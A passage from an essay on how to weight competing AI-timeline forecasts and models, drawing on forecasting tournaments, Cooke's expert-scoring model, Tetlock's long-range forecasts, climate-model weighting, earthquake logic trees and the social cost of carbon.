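From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts forecast risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

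| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But one mistake, expecting AI to improve too slowly, could explain all four. Counting them as a single observation of average strength reduces this to about 2.8 to 1.

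The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than was, and the experts missed by more. So the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Someone weighting the two groups for an AI forecast would therefore get different weights from the AI questions than from the full set.

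Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend-extending one.

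The same comparison should be applied to timeline models. If a model predicts benchmark scores no better than a line through past scores, its accuracy is evidence for the trend but not for the rest of the model.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If all 169 people answered a question, a 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.15 to 0.15, so a weak relationship is still possible.

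We can work out what a low correlation means for weights. Suppose forecaster $i$ gives an event probability $x_i$ and gets weight $w_i$, and the weights sum to one. The weighted average differs from the simple average by

$$r \times \frac{s_w}{\bar{w}} \times s_x,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between weights and forecasts, $s_w$ and $s_x$ are their standard deviations, and $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the weights have one of half the average weight, a correlation of 0.1 moves the combined forecast by one point. A correlation of zero doesn't move it at all. Rewarding the tournament's most accurate forecasters would therefore have hardly changed its average estimates of long-term risk.

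This doesn't show that short-run accuracy is useless for the long run. Suppose the right figure for some risk is 10%. Three accurate forecasters say 9%, 10% and 11%, while three inaccurate ones say 1%, 10% and 19%. Both groups average 10%, so accuracy is uncorrelated with the forecast, even though the accurate forecasters are much closer to the right figure on average. The tournament data could therefore show no correlation even if accuracy carried over perfectly. A correlation wouldn't prove that accuracy carries over either, since accurate forecasters could all share the same wrong view of the long run.

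The tournament can show only whether accurate people believe different things about long-term risk, not whether those beliefs are right, because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's views.

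The tournament also compared people rather than models. A person can forecast a mathematics benchmark and the risk of extinction with no calculation linking the two, but a compute-based timeline model uses the same growth rate for its near-term predictions and its arrival date. Giving a model more weight for an accurate growth forecast can therefore move the combined date a long way, as it did (in the wrong direction) in the earlier example of models A and B.

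One of the tournament's unresolved questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, comes closer to an arrival date. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. When the 2030 questions resolve, the institute plans to compare people's accuracy over the first three years with their accuracy over five to eight years. That will directly test whether accuracy carries over to longer periods, though not to several decades.

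### How Cooke's classical model scores experts

Governments and companies often need estimates of things that nobody can measure in time, such as how likely Asian carp are to establish themselves in Lake Erie. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting experts' estimates, called the classical model. Before or alongside the client's question, each expert answers seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating experts as statistical hypotheses, which means testing each expert's probabilities against data.

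For each seed question, an expert typically gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if the expert is well calibrated. Call these expected shares $p_j$ and the observed shares over $N$ questions $s_j$. The mismatch between them is

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j \ln \frac{s_j}{p_j},$$

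with empty intervals counting as zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. The usual approximation is

$$\text{calibration} = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p)\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts, Ann and Ben, each answer ten seed questions. Ann's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, and her calibration score is 0.83. Ben's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers fall outside ranges he was 90% sure of, and his score is about 0.002.

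An expert could get good calibration with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also scores information. The analyst chooses a range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, with some margin. If interval $j$ takes up a share $b_j$ of that range, the information score for the question is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{b_j}.$$

On a range from 0 to 100, percentiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, while percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. (For quantities that vary over orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the range on a logarithmic scale.)

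An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score. If Ann always gives the wider ranges and Ben the narrower ones, Ben's information score is five times Ann's, but his calibration score is about 460 times lower, so Ann gets 99% of the weight. The usual version also gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast its highest score on the seed questions.

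Cooke scores a whole set of answers together because adding up scores question by question can hide poor calibration. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total from 100 heads as from 50 heads and 50 tails. This is less of a problem when comparing rival models with the logarithmic score, because after 100 heads a rival that had given heads a 90% chance each time would be far ahead.

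### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 professionally commissioned studies from 2006 to 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. When the same questions were used to set and test the weights, Cooke's weights did better in all but one study.

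That test is too easy, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split of that size. Cooke's weights had the higher average score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would occur about one time in a thousand. The average advantage was 44%, whereas on the questions used to set the weights, the score was more than three times as high.

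Performance weighting had the higher combined score because its forecasts gave narrower ranges. They were about twice as informative as the equal-weight forecasts, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. A planner who worries mainly about false confidence about TAI might therefore reasonably prefer equal weights, despite their lower combined score.

Researchers have disagreed about these tests since 2008, when Robert Clemen checked how the method performs on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Cooke's weights performed better in 9 of the 14 studies, which could easily have happened by chance. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the test to 40.

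Cooke argues that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Weighting the experts by their likelihoods on all ten tosses gives them equal weights and a combined forecast of 50%. If the analyst leaves out a tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, so the combined forecast gives the missing toss only a 32% chance of being tails. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the chance of heads to 32%. Over the ten tosses, the combined forecast's likelihood is about a hundredth of what equal weights would give.

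Cooke is right about the bias, but his example also shows a weakness of setting weights from few questions. If a fair coin lands heads six times in ten, likelihood weights favour the first expert by 16 to 1 and give a 76% probability of heads on the next toss. Equal weights would still give the correct probability, 50%.

Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tested every way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies, rather than leaving out one question at a time. Cooke's weights won in 45 of the studies. Some of the 62 were parts of larger studies with the same experts, so Colson and Cooke removed the duplicates, which left 31 wins out of 40. On the same measure, Cooke's weights won in 23 of Colson and Cooke's own 33 studies, for a total of 54 out of 73.

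The evidence seems to favour Cooke's weights over equal weights on average, though Cooke devised the method and co-wrote the largest test of it. In one study, labelled San Diego, equal weights did better no matter what share of the questions was used to set Cooke's weights. His method helped most when the panel included a well-calibrated expert. Its average advantage was 54% where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 14% where it wasn't.

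For timeline models, the larger problem is that these tests scored the weights only on other seed questions. Colson and Cooke tested them this way because, they say, people rarely get to observe the quantities that a study was commissioned to estimate. Their result shows that accuracy on some seed questions carries over to others that the same experts answered in the same study. We still have to assume that it also carries over to the quantities the study was commissioned to estimate.

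### What would serve as seed questions for a timeline model?

A model's inputs are the easiest choice for seed questions. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with the values that Epoch AI used in another timeline model. Superforecasters expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 1.2- to 1.6-fold. The tournament's experts expected 0.15 to 0.23, and Epoch AI used 0.21 to 0.65. Epoch AI later estimated that efficiency tripled each year. That is 0.48 orders of magnitude, which is within its own range and well above the other two. This seed question would favour Epoch AI's inputs, although the estimate used to check them also came from Epoch AI.

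Questions like this test only growth, so questions about when lesser milestones will arrive would be better. For instance, each model could give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the date when AI first automates a fifth of AI research tasks, or first does a week-long programming project without help. A builder who keeps overestimating the compute requirement for lesser milestones may well be overestimating it for TAI.

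Not every method can answer such questions. There is no obvious way to use the number of computations in a human lifetime to estimate how much computation AI would need before it could complete a week-long programming project. Semi-informative priors could treat each milestone as a separate invention that people are attempting, but someone would have to choose a starting date and a first-trial probability for each one.

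Cooke's calibration score also treats seed questions as independent, but AI milestones are correlated. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives ranges for ten benchmarks that all rise and fall together. There is a 5% chance that progress is fast enough to put all ten results above their 95th percentiles. The model's calibration score would then be less than one in a trillion, so one moderately unlucky year would remove it from the ensemble. An analyst could reduce the problem by using one benchmark from each related group and spreading the questions over several years, but collecting ten questions would then take much longer.

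Seed questions might be easier to use on the reviewers who choose the weights. The eight Epoch AI staff members who weighted the five models could each have forecast ten AI quantities a year ahead, and their views could then have counted in proportion to their scores. But the method often relies on very few people. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the most commonly used version of the weights scored exactly the same as the best single expert. If one Epoch AI reviewer had received all the weight, the chance of TAI by 2050 could have been between 16% and 41%, depending on who did best on the ten questions.

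### Forecasts over a year or more

People who forecast well over months tend to keep doing so. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of forecasting competitions, found that psychometric traits helped predict accuracy when forecasters had little history. As results accumulated, past accuracy became the better predictor.

Evidence over longer periods is much harder to find. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts that covered ten years or more and concluded that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score. One 1964 forecast was that automation would progress by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which leaves open whether a program that is good only at IQ tests would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but few forecasts, whether vague or precise,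 came with probabilities. They usually also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult.

The forum post *How feasible is long range forecasting* quotes some data Muehlhauser found from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the right side. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before. This is at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods.

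Commenters on the post pointed out that the curve depends on which questions the organisers asked. Some of the apparent decline may also arise because questions get easier as their deadlines approach. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year, spread evenly. If eleven months pass without it, the chance for the final month is about 2%. A forecaster can therefore become much more confident, and usually more accurate, just by waiting. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* tried to measure the decline using data from forecasting platforms, but found too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion.

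### Twenty-five years later

The best long-range data come from a side project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 and published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

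They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The base-rate forecast in the table gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this forecast is a demanding baseline.

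| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

How quickly accuracy declined depended on the subject. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about a third of the base-rate error at 10 years and half of it at 25. On borders, everyone's error was about two thirds of the base-rate error at 5 and 10 years but nearly 90% of it at 25, so most of the forecasters' advantage had disappeared by then.

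Good short-range forecasters seem to have stayed ahead at longer ranges. The nuclear specialists led at both 5 and 25 years, while the border specialists had no lead at either point. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, found that the nuclear specialists' lead grew with the length of the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people who do better early on also lose accuracy more slowly.

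That is the best evidence that accuracy carries over across decades, but it is limited. It compares groups on two subjects, and only four nuclear specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The three time periods also overlap, so some of the lasting advantage is the same success counted three times. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so for the 1997 forecasts it counts as a change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock told forecasters that their probabilities couldn't fall as the period lengthened, so anyone who gave Pakistan a high probability at 5 years was bound to do well on it at 25.

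Tetlock and colleagues also say that they chose slow-moving subjects, in a fairly calm period, to give forecasters a fair chance. Sceptics can reply that most of the world isn't like that, and AI hasn't been slow-moving since 2020. One explanation they consider for the difference between the two subjects is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains when borders move. A timeline model needs both kinds of forecast. Computation has grown fairly steadily, but there is no established theory of how much computation TAI requires.

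In 1997, the same people also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave 5% for the next 10 years and others gave 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate would hardly change the long-range forecast, much as in the 2022 tournament.

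The specialists' better score also depended on a war not happening. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. A forecaster who expects little to change will usually build up a good record until the event that matters most happens. The same could happen with a timeline model that predicts slow, steady progress, or with one that extends a fast trend that later stops.

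### From a good record to a weight

A forecaster can allow for this doubt explicitly. Suppose a record makes someone 90% sure that model A is better than model B at near-term questions. Let $c$ be the chance that whichever model is better in the near term is also better on the arrival date. The chance that A is better on the date is then

$$0.9c + 0.1(1-c).$$

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which two unbiased models had typical errors of 10 and 15 years and the best weight on the better model was 0.86.

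| Chance that near-term skill carries over ($c$) | Chance that A is better on the date | Best weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

No study has measured $c$ for timeline models. The nuclear forecasts suggest that it can be well above a half, but the border forecasts give no evidence for a value above a half. The value should also depend on which predictions a model got right. For example, $c$ should be higher for a model that correctly predicted how fast AI would take over research tasks than for one that correctly predicted chip prices.

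## How do other fields weight models they cannot yet check?

Climate scientists, earthquake engineers and economists who price carbon emissions also have to combine models whose long-range forecasts no one can check yet. They have done so for decades, and between them have tried equal weights, expert weights and weights based on recent data.

### One model, one vote

Every five or six years, climate research centres run their models on the same emissions scenarios and pool the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, relies heavily on these results. For years it mostly weighted the models equally. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) points out that equal weighting implies every model simulates future climate change equally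 well.

Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, challenged this practice. The roughly 25 models then in use probably behaved like only five to ten independent ones, because some institutions had submitted two or three models that shared code, data and staff. Modellers had also tuned their models partly to the same observations used to judge them. Knutti suspected some social pressure too, since it is more comfortable to be close to other modellers' estimates of a quantity that nobody can measure. But he had no ready replacement, because how well a model reproduced today's climate was usually related only weakly, or not at all, to what it projected.

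Seven years later, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed the formula

$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}.$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between model $i$'s simulation of the past and the observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$. The constant $\sigma_D$ sets how quickly a model's weight falls as its fit worsens, and $\sigma_S$ sets how similar two models must be to count as near-duplicates. The denominator is 1 for a model with no near-duplicates and 2 for a model with one exact copy. It serves the same purpose as the overlap rule for timeline models described earlier.

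Suppose A and B are identical models at a distance of $\sigma_D$ from the observations, and C is an unrelated model at 1.2 times that distance. A and B each get a weight of 0.30 and C gets 0.39, although C fits the past less well.

The weights depend heavily on $\sigma_D$. Knutti and colleagues set it with a perfect model test. They treated each model in turn as the real world, used its simulated past as the observations, and checked whether the other models, once weighted, predicted its future. The smallest $\sigma_D$ that gave trustworthy ranges was 0.37, or 0.57 if each institution could enter only one model. A model at a distance of 0.5 from the observations gets about 240 times the weight of a model at a distance of 1 if $\sigma_D$ is 0.37, and about ten times the weight if it is 0.57.

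The case for weighting was clearest for Arctic sea ice. Some models simulated almost no September ice today, and others projected more ice in 2100 than satellites observe now. The full set of models was inconclusive about 2100, while the weighted set pointed to nearly ice-free Septembers by then under moderate emissions.

### Do the weights help?

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, applied the formula to 33 models of the newest generation, comparing them with observations from 1980 to 2014. Under high emissions, weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C and narrowed the likely range by 13%. In a perfect model test, which treated output from the previous generation of models as the truth, the weights improved the forecasts by about 17% on average.

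Of the measures they examined for scoring models, a model's past warming trend was the most closely related to its future warming, but it was also the noisiest. Two runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions could differ in trend about as much as two different models did. So they combined the trend with four other measures.

In *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026) used a different method, which moved the forecast the other way. They weighted 37 models by their fit to global temperatures from 2016 to 2024. Their median projection for 2100 was 2.67 °C, against 2.39 °C when they used the IPCC's estimate of how strongly temperature responds to emissions. They also report more warming than the unweighted models give. With nine years of data, their formula makes a model's weight proportional to its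 typical error raised to the power −9, so a model with a 20% larger error gets about a fifth of the weight. The period ended with the exceptional warmth of 2023 and 2024, and natural variation may have influenced which models fitted best. Their method did well in tests on past temperatures, but the two results show that weighting models by observations can refer to quite different methods.

Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) warned about this kind of weighting in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*. Weigel illustrates the danger in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* with two systems for forecasting the next season's temperatures. Weights fitted to 40 years of past forecasts did better than equal weights, but weights fitted to fewer than 20 years did worse. He also doubts that the models that best simulate today's climate will remain the best,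 because processes that are small now, such as the release of carbon from warming land, may become large. Timeline models have the same problem with AI speeding up AI research, an effect that has only recently become large enough to measure.

Knutti and colleagues reply that irrelevant measures only produce random weights, which hardly change the average of a large set of models. That doesn't help with timelines, where the set is small. Randomly reassigning Epoch AI's five average weights among its five models would typically shift the estimated chance of TAI by 2050 by six or seven percentage points from the equal-weight figure of 20%. With 35 models that had the same spread of forecasts and of relative weights, the typical shift would be about two points.

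### Models that ran too hot

Giving every climate model equal weight became hard to defend when the newest generation arrived. About a fifth of the new models had a climate sensitivity (the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide) outside the range that other evidence supports, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022). Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that, on average, the new models warmed around 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years.

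In its 2021 report, the IPCC said that no universal, robust method existed for weighting a set of climate models and that expert judgment had to play a part. For its previous report, it had selected sea-ice models by their past performance, but later work found that natural variability had distorted the selection.

For global temperature, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report averaged the results of three studies that had each adjusted the new climate models' projections to fit observed warming. It then gave equal weight to that average and the output of a much simpler model of the Earth's energy balance. The simple model used a range of climate sensitivities based on physical understanding, temperature records and evidence about ancient climates. Carbon Brief calculates that this method produced 15–29% less warming by 2100 than the plain average of the new models, depending on the scenario.

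The half-and-half split gives equal weight to kinds of evidence instead of to individual models, so adding ten more hot models to the set would not have changed the simple model's share.

This remedy worked because climate scientists had evidence about climate sensitivity that did not come from the models. The nearest equivalent for AI would be independent evidence about the compute requirement. The human brain is the obvious candidate, but Cotra has already built her model on it, so it cannot independently check her model, and nobody has a second example from the distant past to compare it with.

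For most other quantities, the IPCC weighted the models equally but gave the range covering the middle 90% of them only about a 66% chance of containing the truth. For a bell curve, that means increasing the standard deviation by about 70%. The extra width allows for errors that none of the models represents, much as reserving some probability for "none of these" would in a set of timeline models.

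### Emergent constraints

Some climate scientists use the differences between models in another way. They look for something observable that predicts the long-run result across the whole set, which they call an emergent constraint. If $x_i$ is model $i$'s value for the observable quantity and $y_i$ is its long-run projection, they fit a line

$$y_i = a + b x_i + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the model's distance from the line, and then put the real world's value of $x$ into it. For example, *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports that models with a steeper warming trend from 1970 to 2014 also tend to project more warming later. The observed trend then indicates which part of the projected range is most credible. A model that warms much too fast is still useful here, because it helps to show where the line runs.

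In 2020 Manuel Schlund and colleagues tested eleven of these relationships that had been published as constraints on climate sensitivity. Most had been developed on the previous generation of climate models, and nearly all were weaker in the new one.

Chance explains part of this. With 25 independent models, a correlation of 0.4 is just large enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Someone who tries 200 unrelated quantities should expect about ten to pass. If the 25 models behave like eight independent ones, the correlation needs to be above 0.7 to pass.

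Other constraints failed because they captured only one cause of the disagreement between models. Several relied on how models simulate low clouds in the tropics and subtropics. In the newer models, much of the extra sensitivity came from clouds over cooler oceans further from the equator, so tropical clouds no longer distinguished the high-sensitivity models from the others.

One constraint that survived concerns snow. Melting snow exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and causes more warming. Alex Hall and Xin Qu showed in 2006 that climate models in which this effect is strong each spring also make it strong under long-term warming. The same physics operates in both cases, and every spring provides another measurement.

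A timeline forecaster could look for something similar, such as a link between the coding uplift each model predicts for next year and its date for TAI. But with five models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, even if the models were independent. The correlation might also reflect only how people built the models. For example, models with faster growth in effective compute give earlier dates, other things being equal, but data on that growth can't test their assumptions about how much compute TAI requires.

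### Earthquake hazard

The designers of a nuclear power station need to know how strongly the ground might shake once in 10,000 years or more, a much longer period than earthquake records cover. They use a logic tree to combine models. Each fork is a question on which experts disagree, such as where the active faults are, how large an earthquake each can produce, or how quickly shaking fades with distance. Each branch is one answer and has a weight. The weight of a path through the tree is the product of its branch weights, so a path with branches of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.09. Cotra's weights on her anchors form a logic tree with a single fork.

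In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute each ran a large study to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Livermore's average hazard estimates were much higher, partly because one of its five ground-motion experts favoured a model that predicted very strong shaking.

One outlier can dominate an average of small probabilities. Suppose four of five equally weighted models put the annual chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth model accounts for 96% of it. The same is true of near-term TAI forecasts. If four models give a 1% chance by some year and one gives 60%, the average is 12.8%, and nearly all of it comes from that one model.

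The US government and the industry asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to sort out the disagreement. In 1997 it reported that the main pitfalls were more in how analysts gathered and combined expert opinion than in the science. It set out four levels of study. At Level 1, a small team reviews the literature and chooses the weights. At Level 2, the team also contacts the people behind the competing models, and at Level 3 it brings them together in workshops. At Level 4, several experts each build their own assessment, and a facilitator combines the assessments.

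The procedure gives people separate roles. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator must consider all the models impartially, including any of their own, and defend the weights. Peer reviewers follow the study and can object before it is finished. The aim is to cover the centre and full range of technically defensible views, not to reach consensus.

These studies can take years, and there is little direct evidence that they produce more accurate hazard estimates, since few sites have been observed for long enough. Their clearer advantage is that a later team can see why a branch got a weight of 0.3 and change that weight when new data arrive.

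### Are the branch weights probabilities?

Seismologists have argued over what model weights mean, much the same question that arises for Epoch AI's five models. In 2005 Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued that the weights on a logic tree rate the models' relative merits and aren't really probabilities. The branches often share data, and no expert thinks that exactly one of them is true. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied that the weights express experts' degrees of belief, and that decision-makers can properly use the average hazard, which treats the weights as probabilities.

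Roger Musson suggested avoiding the problem by reading a weight as the probability that a model is the best one available. This suits timeline models, because someone can think all five are false and still judge which is probably best. The combined 29% for 2050 would then be the chance of TAI if the best of the five models is good enough to rely on, so the forecaster would still need to set aside some probability for the case where none of them is.

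Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn warned in 2011 that quality grades don't become probabilities just because someone rescales them to sum to one. Epoch AI rescaled its reviewers' answers this way.

For some branches, data can help. Instruments have recorded shaking from thousands of earthquakes, so analysts can score models of ground motion directly. Scherbaum and two colleagues proposed in 2009 to set the weights by

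$$w_i \propto 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 p_i(y_n)},$$

where $p_i(y_n)$ is the probability density that model $i$ gave to recording $n$. This takes the average score per recording instead of the total, which is the same as raising the likelihood to the power $1/N$. Ten thousand recordings therefore move the weights no further than one typical recording would. In the earlier example where each question favoured one model over another by a factor of 1.043 on average, the weights would settle at 0.51 and 0.49, however many questions there were. No model takes over, but the data hardly count.

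Many recent hazard studies choose one central model of ground motion, called a backbone, instead of weighting a list of published models. They scale its predictions up and down to represent the uncertainty and weight the scale factors, so publishing another similar model doesn't change the result unless it gives the analysts new information. A timeline forecaster could do this with a compute-based model by setting the requirement at 6, 9 or 12 orders of magnitude above today's effective compute and weighting those three values.

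A tree can also lack the branch that turns out to matter. The earthquake that struck north-east Japan in March 2011 had a magnitude of about 9, and Japan's national hazard maps had not included one that large off that coast, so adjusting the weights on the existing branches would not have helped.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. In 2010 a group of these agencies calculated it with three economic models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, and gave each the same weight. The group chose them because researchers cited them often, and acknowledged that each had different limitations.

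It ran all three models with the same climate sensitivities, the same five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions, and the same discount rates, which set how much less future damage counts than damage today. At a discount rate of 3%, DICE and PAGE gave averages of roughly $28 and $30 a tonne, while FUND gave about $6. The equal-weight average was $21, and leaving out FUND would have raised it to about $29. Changing the discount rate moved the average at least as much, to $5 at 5% and $35 at 2.5%.

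Equal weights let the government avoid saying which model was best, but they also hid what the models disagreed about. Someone who saw only the $21 figure couldn't tell whether FUND's estimate was low because of how it treated farming, sea level or air conditioning, or whether the evidence supported FUND's treatment of any of these.

In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended building one framework from four modules: population and the economy, climate, damages, and discounting. Experts in each subject could then choose the best available method for their module and state its uncertainty. An executive order disbanded the government's working group the same year, and outside researchers did much of the work on the framework. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted a modular calculation in 2023.

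The new version uses one set of economic projections and one simple climate model, but three estimates of damages. The agency kept equal weights only for these estimates, because the experts had no agreed method for damages. The weights made little difference, since at the agency's central discount rate of 2% the three estimates gave about $190, $190 and $200 a tonne for emissions in 2020. The government's interim figure two years earlier had been $51, at a rate of 3%. Lower discounting explains only part of the increase, because at about 2.5% the old method gave $76 and the new one $120. In January 2025 another executive order disbanded the working group, which a new administration had revived, and instructed the agency to consider dropping the calculation.

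In one respect, this quantity is harder to check than an AI timeline. People will eventually know when TAI arrived, but nobody can observe the world both with and without an extra tonne of carbon dioxide.

The modular approach would suit the compute-based timeline models. They could share one forecast of chips, spending and algorithms, chosen by people who study those things, and separate weights would be needed only for the compute requirement and for how much AI speeds up research. This approach wouldn't work for semi-informative priors or phase transitions, which have no such parts, so someone would still have to choose how much weight to give those two relative to the modular model.

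### What carries over to an event that happens once

Climate models differ on clouds, but they all rest on the same physics, including the conservation of energy, and scientists can compare them with temperature records going back to 1850. Timeline models share no comparable theory. Some treat computation as the main driver of progress, while the semi-informative priors model does not specify a driver.

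Seismologists can use a few decades of small earthquakes to roughly estimate how often large ones occur, because in most regions earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. No known law connects the dates of lesser AI milestones with the date of TAI in this way, and TAI, unlike earthquakes, will arrive at most once.

Weights fitted to observations therefore transfer poorly, but the perfect model test doesn't need real outcomes. A forecaster can treat each timeline model as true in turn, generate the near-term data it implies, weight the other models on those data, and check whether the weighted models predict the first model's date. The table applies this test to three simple models, using growth in effective compute as the near-term data. The gap is how many orders of magnitude effective compute must still grow to meet the requirement.

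| Model treated as true | Its wait for TAI | Forecast with equal weights on the other two | Forecast with weights from growth data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth, gap of 6 | 10 years | 9 years | 9 years |
| Tenfold growth, gap of 12 | 12 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| Tenfold growth, gap of 6 | 6 years | 11 years | 12 years |

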